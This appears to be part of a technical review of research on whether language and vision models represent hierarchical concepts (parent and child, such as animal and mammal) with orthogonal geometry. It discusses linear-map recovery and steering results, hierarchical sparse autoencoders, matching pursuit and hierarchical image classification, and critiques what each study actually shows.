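A language model has to connect "Osaka" with Japan well before its final layer, and "Osaka" may take up several tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) studied how hidden layers represent such relations in hierarchies of locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. The study used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, and kept only relations that a model identified correctly in a multiple-choice test.

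Sakata and colleagues learned a linear map from a child's hidden vector to its parent's in a later layer, with a separate map for each domain and each level of the hierarchy. For "Osaka is part of", the method measures how small changes to the hidden vector of "Osaka" would affect the later representation of "Japan", and averages this over many examples. They then approximately inverted each map to get a vector for every parent in the space of the children. Given a new child, they predicted the parent whose vector had the largest inner product with it. The test items came from separate branches, so for locations they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

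They also used the vectors for steering. To make a model place Paris in Germany, they subtracted the vector for France from the hidden state of "Paris" in every layer and added the vector for Germany. They counted the intervention as a success if "Germany" became more likely than "France". The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, along with those of a simpler method that represents each parent by the average of its children.

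| Domain | Correct parent | Correct parent, averages | Steering success | Steering success, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 41% | 67% | 42% |
| Research topics | 52% | 29% | 35% | 5% |
| People | 89% | 47% | 65% | 10% |
| Organisations | 93% | 35% | 57% | 7% |
| Organisms | 72% | 44% | 57% | 18% |

Parents are therefore often linearly recoverable from their children, and the vectors affect the model's predictions. But steering with a parent's vector works less often than recovering the parent. On the organisms that all four models knew, the method found the correct parent 80% of the time in Qwen3 14B, but steering worked only 12% of the time. In Llama 3.2 3B the figures were 90% and 65%. Maps trained on one domain often found the right parents in another, but steering across domains mostly failed.

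Sakata and colleagues got the best performance when they restricted the inverted maps to about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models with 3,000 to 5,000 hidden dimensions. This suggests that each domain uses a fairly small part of the hidden space. The parts differed between domains, but concepts were arranged similarly within them.

None of these measurements tests whether parent and child concepts are orthogonal. The method scales every concept vector to length 1, which removes the length information needed to test relation (a). If the child and parent vectors both have length 1 and a cosine of c, the inner product of the parent with the child minus the parent is c − 1, which is 0 only if the two vectors are identical. At c = 0.71, the cosine in relation (a) would be −0.38. Testing the relation would require computing the cosines from the vectors before rescaling.

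The steering test replaces one parent with another and checks which of the two is more likely. Orthogonality predicts that strengthening "Asia" leaves the odds of Japan against China unchanged, but the test doesn't measure such side effects either.

The small subspaces would matter for such a test because two random vectors have a typical cosine of 0.07 in 200 dimensions, compared with 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. If the concept vectors are confined to about 200 dimensions, a cosine of 0.02 would be less likely to be a side effect of high dimensionality. The nesting of the lists could still produce it, as in the output layer.

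### Concepts that move with context

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) raise a further difficulty for hidden layers in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They measured how a word's hidden vector moves when the prompt changes, for example from a neutral prompt to one about the word's sensory properties, and compared 23 models from six families.

Words did not all move the same way, and the most important single direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation in their movements. Concrete words moved in more similar directions than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. The pattern was partly shared between models, so Hu and colleagues could use the movements in one model to predict those in another better than chance.

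They compare words and prompts, not parents and children, and explicitly set aside the geometry of the unembedding vectors. Still, their result affects how to look for right angles in hidden layers. The unembedding vector for "dog" is fixed, but the word's hidden vector depends on the surrounding text. A right angle between averages over many prompts might not hold within any single prompt, so a test would have to report both.

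### Building the hierarchy into an autoencoder

Some researchers have designed methods that assume this geometry. Good results from such methods are weak evidence that the geometry exists, because a false assumption can still improve an estimate. For example, shrinking an estimated covariance matrix toward a multiple of the identity often makes it more accurate, even though the true matrix does not have that form. These methods also usually differ from their competitors in other ways that could explain the results, such as having more parameters or a different procedure for choosing features.

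Many of these methods are sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of vectors, called features, and write each hidden vector as a sum of a few of them. In 2024, Park and colleagues suggested that the dictionary should contain "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal" instead of "animal", "mammal" and "bird". If the theory is right, these differences would be easier to separate than the concepts themselves, which overlap.

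*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the hierarchy paper, implements a version of this. Each top-level feature, such as "dog", has its own small autoencoder for finer distinctions, such as breeds. The small autoencoder runs only if its parent feature is active, and it contributes at most one finer feature. The vector for "corgi" is then the sum of a "dog" part and a part that distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

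This design imposes the hierarchy but does not require a right angle between parent and child. Any corgi vector is the sum of a dog vector and a remainder, whatever the angle between them, and the training objective does not push the remainder to be orthogonal to "dog". The objective's orthogonality penalty applies only between different top-level features. When Muchane and colleagues removed this penalty in a small experiment on Gemma 2-2B's unembedding vectors, the features they inspected looked just as interpretable and hierarchical. They kept the penalty mainly because it reduced the number of features that never became active.

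The main experiment used one billion hidden vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B for training. The hierarchical autoencoder reconstructed these vectors better than a standard one with the same number of top-level features, with little extra computation. It was also more consistent across languages. Consistency was measured by taking the eight strongest features at the last token of a sentence and of its translation, then counting the features that appeared in only one of the two sets. For English and French, this count averaged 8.4 out of a possible 16 for the hierarchical autoencoder and 9.8 for the standard one.

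The better reconstruction could come from the additional features alone. A useful control would give both designs the same number of features and the same activation rule, and change only the angle between parents and children.

The same project provides some independent support for whitening. Without whitening, the features that the autoencoder learned from the unembedding vectors had no coherent meaning, judging from inspected examples. The cause need not involve hierarchy, because an autoencoder that minimises squared error concentrates on the directions with the largest variance, and whitening makes the variance equal in all directions.

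### Matching pursuit and conditional orthogonality

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume orthogonality across levels of the hierarchy. They call a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if any two features from different levels have an inner product of 0, while features on the same level may overlap. They describe this as a paraphrase of Park and colleagues' definition, but whether it matches depends on what the features are. If the features are "animal" and "mammal", it would make a parent orthogonal to its child, which contradicts Park and colleagues' theory. The two definitions agree on this point if the lower-level feature is "mammal minus animal".

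Costa and colleagues' autoencoder uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects features one at a time. It finds the feature most similar to the input, subtracts the input's projection onto that feature and repeats with the remainder. They prove that the remainder is always orthogonal to the feature just selected. This follows from subtracting a projection, so it holds for any input, including random numbers.

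The next *feature* need not be orthogonal to the previous one. Suppose the algorithm has just selected (1, 0) and the remainder is (0, 1). If the best remaining feature is (0.6, 0.8), the algorithm will select it, even though its cosine with (1, 0) is 0.6. The procedure favors successive features that explain different things, without requiring them to be orthogonal.

Costa and colleagues first tested their autoencoder on artificial data with 20 concepts in two levels, built to be conditionally orthogonal. When concepts on the same level overlapped only moderately, it recovered the structure within and between levels. The standard autoencoders tended to merge children into their parents. Another design, meant for hierarchies, kept the levels separate but introduced negative similarities between siblings. Costa and colleagues' autoencoder also made errors when the overlap within levels was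 high.

Orthogonality was built into that experiment, so its success shows that the method can find orthogonal structure if it exists. In four vision models, the method reconstructed the representations better than other autoencoders that used equally few features. Its full dictionary was further from orthogonal than the standard autoencoders' dictionaries, but the features it selected together for one image overlapped less. The selection procedure favours features with little overlap, so this result doesn't show the angles between the vision models' own concepts. Costa and colleagues present the method as suited to one kind of structure and warn that it may suit other kinds poorly.

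### Hierarchical concepts in images

The most direct use of relation (a) is in image classification. In *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026) want a classifier to support its label with a path through a hierarchy, such as animal, mammal, cat for a picture of a cat. Methods that ignore the hierarchy can return an inconsistent set of concepts for the same picture, such as one that includes "vehicle".

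Their geometric model requires the child minus the parent to be orthogonal to the parent, which is relation (a) word for word. It also requires siblings to form a simplex and each concept's descendants to cluster around it. Their dictionary contains the steps between levels, so the cat vector is

cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

This equation holds for any three vectors, because the intermediate terms cancel. The right angles matter when an algorithm has to work out the steps from an image. In the three-dimensional example from the beginning, the animal vector was (1, 0, 0) and the mammal vector was (1, 1, 0). Subtracting the mammal vector's projection onto "animal" leaves (0, 1, 0), which equals mammal minus animal. If the mammal vector were (2, 2, 0), subtracting the projection would leave (0, 2, 0), but the correct step would be (1, 2, 0). An algorithm could then choose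 the wrong step if another one were closer to (0, 2, 0).

Nguyen and colleagues report that their method identifies the concepts in an image with better precision and recall than earlier sparse methods, and that its classification accuracy is competitive. With few training images per class, it outperforms the other interpretable methods at both tasks. It also recovers concepts better on datasets with no existing hierarchy, for which they build one automatically.

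The model here assumes orthogonality, although Nguyen and colleagues also say that vision-language models support it empirically. That evidence needs to be compared with the same baselines as the WordNet cosines. They say a hierarchy as deep and as broad as WordNet's needs at least 38 dimensions to satisfy the conditions, and the image embeddings they use have 768, which leaves plenty of room for the right angles.

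The method's advantage could also come from being given the hierarchy. Competing methods can select any combination of concepts, while this one searches for a connected path, so selecting "animal" rules out "vehicle". One could test this by keeping the hierarchy and the search procedure but changing the lengths of the concept vectors so that the right angles disappear. If concept recovery hardly got worse, the benefit would come from the hierarchy rather than the orthogonality.
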